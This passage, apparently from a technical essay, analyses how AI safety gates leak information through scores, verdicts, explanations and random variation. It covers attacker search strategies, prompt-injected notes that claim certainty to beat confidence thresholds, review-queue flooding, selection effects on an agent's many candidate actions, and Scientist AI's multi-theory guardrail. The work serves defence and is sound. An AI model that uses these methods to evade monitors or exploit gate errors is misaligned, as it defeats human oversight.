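$$s(x) = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_{20}x_{20}$$

Here *x*ᵢ is 1 if feature *i* is present and 0 if not, and *s* is the log-odds of "forbidden". We also assume the attacker can switch each feature on or off at will. Real networks are far more complicated, but in this model the leaked information is easy to count.

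If the gate returns exact scores, 21 queries reveal the whole model. A query with no features present gives the baseline, and one query for each of the 20 features gives the baseline plus that feature's weight. For example, if the empty query returns a probability of 0.119 (log-odds of −2.0) and one that only names a poison returns 0.332 (log-odds of −0.7), then naming a poison has a weight of 1.3.

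When the gate reveals less, counting bits gives a lower limit on the number of queries. Twenty yes/no answers can distinguish at most 2²⁰ possibilities, or about a million, which is why the game of twenty questions works. In general, an answer with *k* possible values carries at most log₂ *k* bits. Suppose the attacker wants to know each weight to 8 bits, meaning which of 256 possible values it has. The twenty weights then take 160 bits in all, and dividing 160 by the most that one answer can carry gives the minimum:

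| What the gate returns | Possible answers | Most bits per query | Fewest queries for 160 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or no pass | 2 | 1 | 160 |
| Pass, review or block | 3 | 1.58 | 101 |
| A probability in steps of 0.1 | 11 | 3.46 | 47 |
| A probability in steps of 0.01 | 101 | 6.66 | 25 |

A real attacker would need more queries than this, because an answer provides the maximum information only if all its possible values are equally likely. Verdicts alone may never be enough, because an attacker cannot learn the absolute size of the weights from them. Doubling every weight, along with the baseline's distance from the threshold, would double every input's *margin* (the distance between its score and the threshold) without changing any verdict.

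A gate that answers several questions at once can leak information faster. The four yes/no probabilities in Jev's moderation setup, given in steps of 0.01, could alone carry up to 26.6 bits.

But an attacker needs only one harmful input that passes, not the weights. Finding one can take far fewer queries than learning the model, or far more. Suppose a harmful request scores 1.2 above the threshold, and the attacker has ten possible edits that don't change its meaning. Three of the edits lower the score by 0.5 each, and the other seven raise it by 0.4 each. Using two of the three lowers the score by only 1.0, so the gate still blocks the request. Using all three lowers it by 1.5 and the request passes, but adding any one of the other seven cuts the reduction to 1.1, which is too little. Only one of the 1,024 possible combinations of edits works.

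An attacker who sees scores tries the edits one at a time, keeps those that lower the score, and succeeds within 11 queries, including one for the original request. An attacker who sees only verdicts gets the same block for every combination of edits except the one that works, and needs 512 tries on average to find it.

This advantage is greatest when an attack needs several small changes and other changes make it less likely to pass. If the other seven edits had no effect, the attacker could apply all ten at once and pass on the first attempt, with or without scores. If a single edit lowered the score by 1.3, the attacker could find it within ten queries by trying the edits one at a time, again with or without scores.

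An attacker who can see scores can also measure how much a false claim lowers the estimated harm. In the earlier pharmacy example, claiming to work in a pharmacy lowered it from 20% to 4%, a fall of 1.79 in log-odds. The attacker could test dozens of such claims in dozens of queries, then use the most effective one or share it with others.

### What the experiments found

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, proposed a general formula for this trade-off. Suppose each reply leaks *I* bits, on average, about the property the attacker is after, such as whether an attack succeeds. They put the minimum number of queries needed to bring the chance of failure down to ε at

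$$N_{\min} = \frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I}$$

For a 1% chance of failure, the numerator is 6.64. An attacker who gets 0.01 bits per reply would need about 660 queries, and one who gets 0.1 bits would need about 66.

The formula doesn't always give the minimum number of queries. If a single reply settles a yes/no question, it leaks one bit and one query is enough, but the formula gives seven. It works better as an approximation when each reply gives only a faint, noisy hint, which is closer to what an attacker faces with a model that nearly always refuses.

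Kaneko and Baldwin tested the formula on seven language models with three kinds of attack: extracting a hidden system prompt, getting the model to produce harmful text, and recovering documents that the model had been trained to forget. An attacker who saw only the model's answers needed about a thousand queries. Also showing the attacker the *logits*, the numbers from which a model computes the probability of each word, cut this to about a hundred, and showing the model's written reasoning cut it to a few dozen. For adaptive attacks, which use the feedback from earlier queries, the number of queries was almost exactly inversely proportional to the estimated leak. Attacks that only rephrased the request needed far more queries and gained nothing from the logits.

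These results apply to gates only by analogy, because the leak came from the attacked model's own output and there was no separate gate. Still, the model's logits reflect how close it came to giving the answer, much as a gate's score reflects how close an input came to passing. The model's written reasoning likewise resembles a gate's explanation of its decision.

A direct comparison on gates found a much smaller effect. For each system, Li and colleagues took the 50 blocked requests closest to the threshold by their measure and ran a search that added phrases from a pool of nine, with at most eight queries per request. These are the numbers of requests that got through:

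| What the search could see | Jev | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 5 of 50 | 11 of 50 |
| Verdicts only | 4 of 50 | 14 of 50 |

With so few requests, either difference could be due to chance. The probabilities did save some queries on Jev, where the median successful search took four queries with them and six without. Guiding the search by a combined measure of all five answers, instead of the harmful-request probability alone, didn't help. That search succeeded on 3 requests against Jev and 10 against GPT-6 Astra.

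The small pool probably explains much of this. With nine phrases and eight queries, a request is likely to get through with one or two phrases or not at all, and in those cases scores add little. The phrases came mostly from attacks that had already worked on LLM judges, so they suit a search against GPT-6 Astra better than one against Jev. GPT-6 Astra's probabilities may also be a poor guide, because the team could get them only by asking the model to write a number in its reply. And since its verdict changes on 7.5% of identical repeats, some requests may have got through only because the search queried it repeatedly.

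Wu and Lim ran a longer adaptive search, making 24 further attempts on each of their 510 cases. They chose from 72 combinations of fixed text and kept a new version only if Jev's reported probability for the attacker's action rose by at least 0.01. The mean of the highest probabilities found rose from 0.043 to 0.084, with most of the gain in the first eight attempts. Some high readings are due to chance, and a search that keeps the highest ones includes them. In fresh calls, the average gain was slightly lower, at 0.035.

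Success rose from 9 cases (1.8%) to 18 (3.5%). The scores helped the search raise the probability of the attacker's action, but in most cases no wording it tried raised that probability enough to change the choice. Wu and Lim did not run a version where the attacker saw only verdicts, so nobody knows how many of the nine extra successes depended on the scores. An attacker without scores would also have covered a third of the 72 combinations by trying 24 at random.

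Scores probably help an attacker more in a longer search. Kaneko and Baldwin allowed up to 2,000 queries, compared with 8 and 24 in the tests on Jev, so the result of 5 against 4 isn't evidence that publishing scores is safe. Hiding scores doesn't stop attacks either, since a search using only verdicts got 14 of 50 requests past GPT-6 Astra.

Hiding scores makes an attacker's search longer, but the full search against Jev took only about 200 seconds and cost $0.05. Hiding the score therefore does little unless the operator also limits the number of attempts.

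### Leaks through refusals and explanations

A verdict can reveal more than whether a message was allowed or blocked. In TypeSafe's recommended setup, a user who is sent to the support path for self-harm learns which question the message triggered. A human review takes longer than an automatic block, so a user can often recognise one from the delay, even if the reply is worded the same. The delay then gives them a coarse score, because they know the highest hazard probability was from 0.35 up to 0.70.

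The operator can remove these clues with a *uniform refusal*, meaning the same words after the same delay for everything the gate stops. The attacker then gets at most one bit per query, which is whether it passed. It is hard to reveal less when the attacker is also the user, because a useful answer shows that the request passed. Even an attacker who plants instructions in a web page and never sees the gate's reply may learn the verdict, for example by having the page ask an AI agent to email them and checking whether the email arrives.

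Uniform refusals have a downside, and it is too serious to accept for self-harm because someone at risk needs the support path. Providing that path matters more than withholding the bit of information it reveals to an attacker.

A gate also leaks information if its verdict on the same input varies at random. An attacker can send that input many times and count how often it passes. An input that passes one time in twenty is probably closer to the threshold than one that never passes, so the count works as a rough score. The LLM judges in the October 2026 comparison would leak more this way than Jev, whose verdicts were more consistent.

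Li and colleagues found that Jev's raw severity grade changed on 75% of identical repeats, but usually by too little to cross a threshold and change the verdict. A customer who sees the raw grade therefore can't tell from one call whether an edit lowered it. This gives limited protection, because averaging 100 independent readings cuts the random error tenfold. In the experiments on language models, making the replies less random reduced the leak and increased the number of queries an attacker needed.

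Explanations can reveal the most. In the example with 20 features, suppose the gate lists the four that counted most against a request. There are 4,845 possible sets of four, so the explanation can carry up to 12.2 bits, nearly twice as much as a score in steps of 0.01. It also shows the attacker what to change, which a single score does not. A chatbot with a trained refusal may give this away when it identifies which part of a request was the problem. The same explanation helps honest users, who can remove that part and ask again.

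### Asking a Predictor about its own estimates

Scientist AI may also leak information because its Predictor exists to answer questions. This is an untested deduction from the definitions in the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues.

Queries can concern statements in ordinary language, mathematics or code. Designers could exclude some topics from the allowed queries, but not the harm *H*, because the scaffold itself has to query it. The paper also requires that training give such queries a minimum weight. Unless the scaffold prevents it, a user could therefore ask how likely *H* would be if the system released a particular answer, and would receive the gate's own estimate.

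An attacker might find this more useful than an ordinary score, because they could ask about a request without making it. The operator's log would then contain questions about risk instead of blocked attempts.

The withholding rule compares two estimates, one for releasing the answer and one for abstaining. The attacker could also request each estimate separately and see which one their edits change.

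Blocking these questions by their wording would not work well, because a user can paraphrase the harm or ask about the posterior indirectly. Bengio and colleagues treat statements such as "the posterior probability of *y* given *x* is below *b*" as legitimate, since each has a definite truth value once the prior and data are fixed. A user could ask whether the probability is below 50%, then below 25% or 75%, and so on, halving the remaining range each time. If the Predictor answered reliably, seven questions would locate the probability to within one percentage point.

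An explanation would reveal even more. The design includes an *Explainer*, which proposes intermediate statements for the Predictor to weigh. The system can return these statements with a numerical answer so that people can inspect the reasoning. But the statements returned with a harm estimate would show an attacker the considerations behind it, perhaps including whether the user really works in a pharmacy, and the attacker could then ask about each one in turn.

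In principle, the withholding rule covers all of this, because the scaffold applies it to every query. If releasing a harm estimate would help someone cause harm, the Predictor should give a higher probability of *H* for releasing it than for abstaining, and a large enough difference would make the scaffold return "noprediction". The deployment context can include earlier queries, so the fiftieth variation on a question could get a different verdict from the first. The rule depends on the consequences of a release, so it applies equally to paraphrases, indirect questions and explanation traces. A filter on wording would have to anticipate each of these.

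A single estimate usually helps an attacker only a little, so many releases can each stay below α even when their combined risk is high, as when a user splits a harmful request into many questions. The system therefore also needs a limit on the total risk. The rule also depends on the Predictor's assessment of how useful its own estimates would be to an attacker, which could be wrong on the unusual inputs an attacker looks for.

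A simpler precaution is to keep the gate separate from any service that answers open-ended questions. If outsiders can only send requests to the chatbot or agent that the gate protects, they cannot directly ask the Predictor for an estimate. This separation removes no functionality when the Predictor serves only as a gate. When it also works as a research assistant, the operator must rely more on the withholding rule.

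### Choosing who sees what

Showing scores helps users appeal and lets outside auditors find problems that can't be seen in the verdicts alone. Suppose a gate has a threshold of 0.70. If it blocks a harmless request, the user has a stronger case for appeal at 0.71 than at 0.99. If harmless requests average 0.60 in one dialect and 0.40 in another, the verdicts might look equally good for both groups until the operator lowers the threshold. Auditors also need the probabilities to check calibration, that is, whether about a fifth of the requests given a 20% chance of being harmful turn out to be harmful.

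Secrecy can also protect a bad gate from criticism. If nobody outside the company can examine the scores, the people most motivated to look for errors are attackers, who won't report what they find.

The case for hiding scores is strongest when the gate is private. An attacker can practise with full scores on any model they can buy, but to attack a private gate they have to practise on a similar public model, and they succeed less often.

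| What the operator discloses | Effect on an attacker's search | Effect on appeals and audits |
|---|---|---|
| Full scores to everyone | Every failed attempt shows whether it came closer | Anyone can contest a borderline case or, with outcome data, check calibration |
| Rounded scores to everyone | Small improvements often disappear | Rough calibration checks still work, except for rare harms |
| Verdicts, with the category of harm | The attacker learns which check to work on | Users know what to contest; outsiders can count errors but not check calibration |
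| Uniform refusals | At most one bit per query | Users can appeal but don't know what to argue against |
| Uniform refusals for users, full scores for auditors | At most one bit per query, unless an auditor's account leaks | Auditors can check everything; users have to rely on them |

Rounding the displayed probability hides the effect of an edit most near 0 and 1 and least in the middle of the scale. Suppose an edit lowers the log-odds by 0.5. Starting from 0.990, the probability falls to 0.984, and a display in steps of 0.1 shows 1.0 both times. Starting from 0.900, the same edit lowers the probability to 0.845, and the display changes from 0.9 to 0.8. Rounding therefore slows an attacker who starts with a blatantly harmful request, but it slows them much less once they are near a typical threshold.

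For rare catastrophes, rounding hides the score from everyone, including auditors, who need the unrounded figures, preferably in log-odds.

An operator can give different people different information, and for a gate against serious misuse, the last row of the table is probably the best default. It can keep most of the benefits of openness. When a user appeals, a reviewer can see the full score and explanation but reply only with a new verdict, so an attacker learns just one bit per appeal and must wait for a human to review each one. The operator can also publish totals, such as how many cases in each range of probability later turned out to be harmful. The public can then check calibration without seeing the score of any single input, though outsiders would need an auditor to confirm that the operator reported the totals honestly.

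Lower stakes can justify revealing more. On a hobby forum, a wrongly blocked message and a harmful one that gets through are both just nuisances, so the forum may do better to show its users the category and a rounded score.

Developers who train AI agents face the same choice in a less obvious form. If they subtract the gate's harm estimate from the agent's reward for each proposed action, the agent learns to avoid actions that the gate scores as risky, as intended. But the training process also receives the full score for every proposal, possibly millions of times, so it can exploit small errors in the gate that would never show up in a verdict. Developers who want to train on harm estimates should deploy a second, separately trained gate and keep its scores out of the reward.

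## Decide what the reported probability can be trusted for

If a gate's harm probabilities are calibrated, about one in 200 of all the requests it scores at 0.5% will turn out to be harmful. A reviewer who sees that score will probably read it as the risk of the particular request under review. That reading is correct if nothing else distinguishes the request from the others with the same score, but not when someone has picked the request because of how the gate would score it.

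### When calibration survives selection

If a harm estimator scores 100,000 ordinary requests below 1%, with an average score of 0.5%, and 500 of them are harmful, it is well calibrated on those requests. But if an attacker tries many harmful requests and keeps only those that score below 1%, the harm rate among the kept requests is 100%, even though the estimator hasn't changed.

The operator may not notice the attack in a calibration check on total traffic. If the attacker gets 200 requests through, the harm rate among all low-scoring requests rises from 0.50% to 0.70%, which is still below 1%.

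Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Funnel*, worked out when calibration survives selection. Let *Y* be 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, let *S* be the score, and let *A* be 1 if someone selects the request. If the score was calibrated before the selection, its error among the selected requests is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y - S \mid A=1, S] = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Y, A \mid S)}{\Pr(A=1 \mid S)}$$

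The covariance on top measures whether harmful requests are more likely to be selected than harmless ones with the same score. It is zero if the selector goes only by the score and chance, or if the selector has only the information the estimator had and the estimator made the best possible use of it. It is not zero if the selector knows more about the outcome.

In a simplified case, all 100,000 requests have a score of exactly 0.5%, and the selector picks the 500 harmful ones. The covariance is 0.005 − 0.005² = 0.004975, and the chance of selection is 0.005. Dividing the covariance by the chance of selection gives an error of 0.995, and adding the score of 0.005 gives a harm rate of 1 among the selected requests.

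The attacker knows their own intention, which is not among the estimator's inputs. Even an estimator that computed the posterior exactly would have the same problem. It would report a probability of one in 200, which is correct given its inputs, because for every attacker, 199 harmless users send requests that look like the attacker's.

The effect can be large even without an attacker. In Microsoft's search advertising, a model scores how relevant each ad is, a filter removes some ads, and an auction uses the scores of the rest. Somani and colleagues compared the scores with separate relevance judgements in two regions. The average gap between score and observed frequency was 1.6 and 1.9 percentage points before the filter, and 7.8 and 8.1 points after it. The model hadn't changed, but among ads with similar scores, the filter had kept the less relevant ones.

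They also simulated selection on a public advertising dataset. The average score of the selected cases was off by 0.4 to 0.8 points when the selector had the same features as the scoring model, and by 6.8 to 7.7 points when the selector had features that the scoring model lacked.

They recalibrated the scores on the ads that survive the filter, which cut the error just before the auction by 60% and 71%. A gate operator could do the same if a classifier that needs little compute removes the obvious cases before the rest reach the harm estimator. But recalibrating requires a labelled sample of the cases that get through, and the sample is useful only while the selection stays the same. In advertising, recalibrating on the winning ads changes which ads win, so the scores may need recalibrating again. An attacker would deliberately change their requests, which could also make the sample unrepresentative.

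### An agent with a thousand candidates

The same thing can happen when nobody intends any harm. Suppose an AI agent proposes 1,000 candidate actions, and the scaffold runs the one with the lowest estimated harm probability if that estimate is below 5%. Each candidate has a true harm probability of 12%, or log-odds of −2, so none should pass. The estimator's errors in log-odds are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.5.

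The lowest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 3.24 standard deviations below the mean. The expected lowest estimate is therefore

$$-2 - 3.24 \times 0.5 = -3.62$$

which is a probability of 2.6%. The action passes easily, and its true risk is still 12%.

The number of candidates makes most of the difference:

| Candidates | Expected lowest estimate | Chance that at least one is below 5% |
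|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 3% |
| 10 | 5.9% | 26% |
| 100 | 3.7% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 2.6% | Almost 100% |

The scaffold here selects by score alone, which does damage only because the estimator is miscalibrated on these candidates, which all carry a 12% risk whatever their scores. A calibration test on everyday actions could easily miss this. If the true log-odds of those actions have a standard deviation of 2, the estimator's errors account for only 6% of the variation in its scores, and an estimate two units below the average would be only about 0.12 too low. The agent's candidates all have the same true risk, so errors account for all of the variation in their scores.

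Real candidates usually differ in risk. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula that covers both cases. If the true values have a standard deviation of *s* and the independent errors one of *e*, the best-looking of *K* candidates looks better than it is by an average of

$$\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}\,\kappa_K$$

where κ is the expected maximum of *K* standard normal draws, or 3.24 for 1,000. With *s* = 0 this gives the 1.62 of the example. If *s* and *e* are both 0.5, the lowest estimate averages −4.29 (1.4%), while the chosen action's true log-odds average −3.15 (4.1%). The scaffold has found an action much safer than the typical 12%, and one that deserves to pass, but the score understates its risk by a factor of three. Choosing the lowest score was sensible. Reporting it as the risk would be a mistake.

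Hu and Tang measured how much scores overstate accuracy when language models rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it does better on a small set of test questions. With 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on unseen questions. With 256 questions, which measure each rewrite more precisely, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

The best-known parallel in AI is *reward-model over-optimisation*. A reward model is a network that predicts how highly people would rate a chatbot's answer. Developers train chatbots to raise this predicted rating, but after a while it keeps rising even though the answers have stopped improving or got worse. A harm estimator that ranks an agent's candidates, or supplies part of its reward, is exposed to the same problem, except that the search is for low scores. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) argues that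 picking the best of many answers can also damage the calibration of their stated confidence, even if a noise-free verifier does the picking.

This kind of selection also bypasses part of the argument for Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many queries, which they expect to be rare. But an agent with 1,000 candidates needs only one underestimate, which can come from an uncoordinated error.

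An operator can lower the threshold as the number of candidates grows. Blocking all 1,000 of the 12% actions with 95% reliability would require a threshold of about 1.9% instead of 5%, which would also block many actions that are safe enough.

The alternative is to correct the estimates. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, recommended Bayesian adjustment, which they called "disciplined skepticism". It pulls extreme estimates back towards the prior, which is what was likely beforehand, and in the first example it should pull all of them back to 12%. But the prior is hard to know. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warn in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that Bayesian estimates are sensitive to the choice of prior, arguably more so under selection. If an operator takes the prior from the agent's own candidates, the agent can also influence it,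 for example by adding hundreds of harmless ones.

### Blocks that barely hold

To reverse a block, an attacker has to lower its score by at least the margin between the score and the threshold. In *One Word Opens the Gate*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026) found that the median probability behind a correct block on one open model was 0.57, against a threshold of 0.5. That is a margin of 0.28 in log-odds, compared with 4.6 for a block at 0.99. An edit that lowers every score by 0.28 in log-odds would reverse half of the correct blocks.

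A well-calibrated estimator can still have narrow margins, because it should give ambiguous requests middling probabilities, which are close to a typical threshold. An overconfident estimator has wider margins, but these make both its mistakes and its correct blocks harder to reverse.

A review band between "pass" and "block" helps if it is wide enough that an attack can't move a request across it. The recommended band for Jev, from 0.35 to 0.70, is 1.47 wide in log-odds. The pharmacy claim from the earlier example lowered the estimate by 1.79, so a claim of the same strength could take a request from just above 0.70 to 0.28, where it would pass without review. An operator who knows how far the strongest attacks move a score can make the band wider than that, but more requests will then need review.

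### Confidence as a reason to call a person

Sending low-confidence verdicts to a reviewer protects a gate only if attacked inputs tend to come with low confidence.

In one encouraging test from the October 2026 comparison, Li and colleagues took the 79 harmful requests that Jev had stopped and added the sentence asking only why someone might make such a request. The verdict softened for 19 of them, with twelve going from block to review and seven passing. Jev's confidence in its severity grade was below 0.7 for all seven, so a rule sending cases below that threshold to a person would have caught them. Only one of the 19 had a confidence of 0.7 or more, and it was among the twelve that went to review.

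However, finding no confident escapes among only seven cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 40%. The attack also was not designed to raise the reported confidence.

*Ranked but Not Stopped* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) tested attacks on five systems that sorted news articles by topic. The attacks were notes, planted in the articles, that named a wrong topic. The task is unrelated to harm, but the systems return a probability for each option, as Jev does, and an operator could use the top probability in the same way.

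On four of the five systems, confidence appeared to separate successfully attacked answers from clean ones well. In random pairs of one attacked and one clean answer, the attacked answer had the lower confidence 86% to 90% of the time, where chance would give 50%. On the fifth system the figure was 55%, which may be no better than chance.

Yao and colleagues then used 100 separate clean articles to set a cut-off that would stop at most 5% of clean answers. On the three systems accessed through a provider's API, this cut-off missed 51% to 70% of the successful attacks that used a plain note. The samples were small, and the confidence intervals for the individual systems extend from 21% to 100%. When the note included one added sentence claiming that the label was certain, the cut-off missed 99% to 100% of successful attacks. The added sentence also raised the attack's success rate from 21–60%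 to at least 99%.

A signal can rank attacked answers below most clean ones and still stop few attacks. Suppose 90 of 100 clean answers have a confidence of 0.99, and the other ten are spread evenly between 0.50 and 0.70. Every attacked answer has a confidence of 0.80, which is lower than 90% of the clean ones. But an operator who is willing to stop only five clean answers has to put the cut-off near 0.60, and all the attacks pass. Raising the cut-off to 0.85 would double the false alarms and stop every attack, but only until the attacker found a wording that raised the confidence to 0.90. The cut-offs in the study were between 0.62 and 0.70, while most clean answers had a confidence close to 1.

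Checking the answer with a second system didn't help much either. When Yao and colleagues gave the same attacked article to another of the three systems, it chose the attacker's topic in 99% to 100% of the cases where the first had. On the fifth system, text from an automatic search raised the median confidence to 0.98 for attacked answers, compared with 0.91 for clean ones. A cut-off that sent low-confidence answers to a person would therefore have flagged the clean cases first.

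The attack on Jev uses a sentence that gives a reason to see less harm, while the attack on the news sorters uses notes in the articles that specify an answer and, in the stronger version, also call for certainty. *JevBreak* (Birur, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested seven decision models and likewise found that a confidence threshold did not reliably screen out its attack, which succeeded 32% to 99% of the time depending on the model.

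Sending low-confidence verdicts to a person is still worth doing, since it needs no extra computation and catches ordinary errors as well as some attacks. An operator should judge it by the share of attacks it stops at a false-alarm rate the reviewers can handle, and should include attacks that make the estimator report certainty. A good ranking score is only weak evidence that this share is high.

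### Attacks that aim for the review queue

Every rule that sends more cases to human reviewers also gives an attacker more to gain by wasting the reviewers' time. Suppose a gate sends 1,000 harmless and 80 harmful requests to review on a normal day, and the reviewers can read 1,200 a day. If an attack doubles the number of harmless requests, the queue grows to 2,080. If the reviewers read in random order, they miss about 34 of the 80 harmful requests.

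Li and colleagues tried this by adding a sentence to harmless requests saying that the wording might sound alarming but was legitimate. The three GLM judges stopped between 9% and 12% of the requests without the sentence, and between 19% and 31% with it. The sentence had no clear effect on the two GPT judges or on Jev, which already stopped more than a quarter of the unaltered requests. The requests in the test set resemble harmful ones, so all of these rates would probably be lower on ordinary traffic.

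Failed attempts to evade the gate can also fill the review queue. In the test on Jev, 19 requests received softer verdicts, and 12 of those went to review. None of the 12 got an answer, but a person had to review each one, whereas the gate had previously blocked them automatically. An attacker who sends thousands of such requests may benefit from the backlog even if none of them passes.

An attacker can also cause false flags on traffic that other people send. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* that someone can alter harmless images in ways people can't see, so that safety models flag the images as unsafe and block honest users who later upload them.

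When the queue is full, operators tend to raise the threshold or turn off the confidence rule, which lets through some harmful requests those settings used to catch. It is safer to decide in advance how to handle a full queue. For severe harms, that could mean holding the request until someone has read it, even though this lets an attacker slow the service down.

### What the score can be used for

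A calibrated score is very useful on ordinary traffic. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares two safety models that check text and images. One returns only a label. Its confidence differed from its accuracy by 4.3 percentage points on average, and rescaling the scores with a single parameter reduced that gap to 1.5. The other writes out its reasoning before it answers, and 99.8% of its scores were practically zero or one. When the threshold was set to stop only 1% of harmless inputs, this model kept about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful ones, because so many inputs had the same score.

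With a graded score, an operator can estimate how many reviewers a new threshold would require before introducing it, and reviewers can read the most dangerous-looking cases first. This ordering keeps some of its value under attack. In the news test, attacked answers were less confident than clean ones in 70% to 79% of random pairs, even with the note that claimed certainty. But relying on the ordering alone would be unwise, since an attacker can aim for the bottom of the list. The operator can check what the ordering misses by reviewing a few random low-scoring cases, including requests that passed.

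Auditors should check calibration separately for each way that inputs reach the gate, including actions chosen by an agent and requests that follow a string of blocked near-copies. If 200 requests each scored below 1% after forty blocked variants, and 150 of them turned out to be harmful, then the harm rate for low-scoring requests with that history was 75%. Pooling them with 100,000 ordinary requests would hide this.

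A report should not present an input's score as its risk if someone selected that input. "This action has a 2.6% chance of causing harm" may be a fair statement about an agent's only proposal. If the agent made 1,000 proposals, the person approving the action needs to know that, and how often actions chosen the same way have caused harm. Without a record of those outcomes, the 2.6% shows only that the action passed the gate.

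## Check whether Bayesian caution makes the estimator harder to fool

Scientist AI is meant to weigh many theories of the world, to store what people write as claims instead of facts, and to reason through intermediate statements that the Predictor scores one by one. Each feature could make a harm estimator harder to manipulate than the systems in the attack studies. So far LawZero has reported no test of any of them against an attacker. Its *Research* page includes a study of whether language models notice noise in their own activations, but nothing on inputs designed to fool a harm estimate. The case for the design therefore depends on arguments and on evidence from related systems.

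### The most alarming theory that is still plausible

An average over theories can hide a danger that only a few of them predict. Bengio and colleagues (2024) explain this with a committee whose members hold different theories that fit the data equally well. One member's theory is correct, but nobody knows whose. If the members vote, the majority can overrule the one who is right. If the committee instead adopts its members' highest harm estimate, that estimate is at least as high as the correct one.

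Theories rarely fit the data equally well, so the method first discards the implausible ones. For each proposed action, the guardrail takes four steps:

1. It ranks the theories by posterior probability.
2. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction β of the combined posterior of that theory and all those above it. (The paper calls this cut-off α, the letter that the withholding rule uses for its threshold.)
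3. It computes the probability of harm under each theory it has kept.
4. It takes the highest of these probabilities and rejects the action if it exceeds a limit *C*.

Suppose there are four theories, β is 0.1 and *C* is 10%:

| Theory | Posterior | Posterior needed to stay in | Kept? | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.060 | Yes | 1% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.085 | Yes | 2% |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.095 | Yes | 30% |
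| 4 | 0.05 | 0.100 | No | 90% |

The guardrail reports 30% and rejects the action. The posterior-weighted average over all four theories is 8.6%, which would have passed. To get the action through, an attacker has to lower theory 3's estimate below 10% while keeping the estimates from the first two theories below 10% as well.

Someone who can plant training data could also try to lower theory 3's posterior. A drop from 0.10 to 0.09 would remove the theory from the set and reduce the reported probability from 30% to 2%. A smaller β would prevent this, but with β at 0.04 the guardrail would also keep theory 4 and report 90%.

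The paper proves a guarantee for this method. Let τ* be the true theory and *P*(τ*) its prior probability. If β is less than δ·*P*(τ*), then with probability at least 1−δ,

$$P(H \mid x, \tau^*) \le \max_{i \in \text{kept}} P(H \mid x, \tau_i)$$

at every moment and for every context *x*, which includes the proposed action. The proof tracks the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior, which never rises on average as data come in. It behaves like a share price that nobody can expect to profit from, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. With probability at least 1−δ, the true theory's posterior therefore never falls below δ times its prior. That is more than β, so the guardrail keeps the true theory, and the maximum can't be lower than that theory's own estimate.

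The guarantee covers every context at once, so it holds no matter who proposes an action or how many actions they have tried. That property suits a guardrail under attack, but the guarantee assumes that the guardrail computes every posterior and every harm probability exactly.

The paper also has a simpler rule, which uses the theory with the highest product of posterior and harm probability. In the example, the rule would use theory 4 and report 90%. The rule's guarantee starts only after some unknown amount of data and requires independent observations, which attackers who learn from one another's attempts don't produce.

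### The price in false alarms

Bengio and colleagues tested both rules in the simulation with ten options and a hidden string of ten binary digits. They set the explosion level near the average reward of the best option, so that the most rewarding choices were also the most dangerous. An episode lasted up to 25 choices and ended early if the guardrail rejected every option. For comparison, they also tested a guardrail that used the posterior average and one that was given the true theory.

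The results, from 10,000 episodes per setting, depended strongly on β. With β close to 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. With β close to 0, it rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward, even when the limit *C* was generous. At intermediate values, it did about as well as the posterior average, with sometimes more and sometimes fewer explosions. The simpler rule was about as conservative as a very low β.

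In the same simulation, with a large β, the reported maximum was at or above the true harm probability more often overall than the theory guarantees. But it was usually too low for actions with a true harm probability of 50%. The good overall result came from less dangerous actions, and an attacker would choose the dangerous ones.

The settings that worked reasonably well in the simulation came with no guarantee. Each of the 1,024 possible strings had a prior of 1/1,024, so a guarantee with 95% confidence requires β to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. In a realistic model of the world, the true theory would have a far smaller prior. The 2026 paper suggests a prior that favours short descriptions. If each extra bit halves a theory's prior, a 100-bit theory has a prior of about 10⁻³⁰, and β has to be smaller still. The guardrail would then have to include nearly every theory that the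 data haven't made extremely improbable, and for almost any action at least one of them would probably predict disaster.

Some simple theories may keep predicting harm from harmless actions no matter how much data comes in. To limit this, Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour for the agent to learn from. An attacker could also exploit over-caution to flood the reviewers with false alarms. Causing a false alarm requires raising only one plausible estimate above the limit, whereas getting a harmful action past the guardrail requires lowering all of them below it.

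### Whether the true theory is in the set

The guarantee fails if the set of theories doesn't include the true one. A short critique, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, argues that nobody can check this condition independently, because confirming that the set contains an adequate model of the world would require the same assurance that the bound was supposed to provide. The forum LessWrong automatically rejected the critique under its rule against writing by language models, so the critique carries little authority compared with the bound, which Bengio and colleagues published at a peer-reviewed conference in 2025. The objection is still sound, and Bengio and colleagues state the condition openly in their paper.

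Bengio and colleagues don't appear to have replied to the post, but two of their papers are relevant to it. The 2024 paper notes that with independent data, if the true theory is missing, the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to it. The post therefore goes too far in claiming that nothing approximate survives. But a theory can be closest overall and still be badly wrong about a rare kind of harm. The 2026 paper makes a missing true theory less likely by admitting any theory that can be written as a computer program. However, this gives each theory a smaller prior, which forces β down and increases false alarms.

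When a gate is under attack, the set of theories has to include some in which people write messages to fool the gate. If every theory treats a new trick as ordinary text, using the most alarming one doesn't help.

### One network behind all the theories

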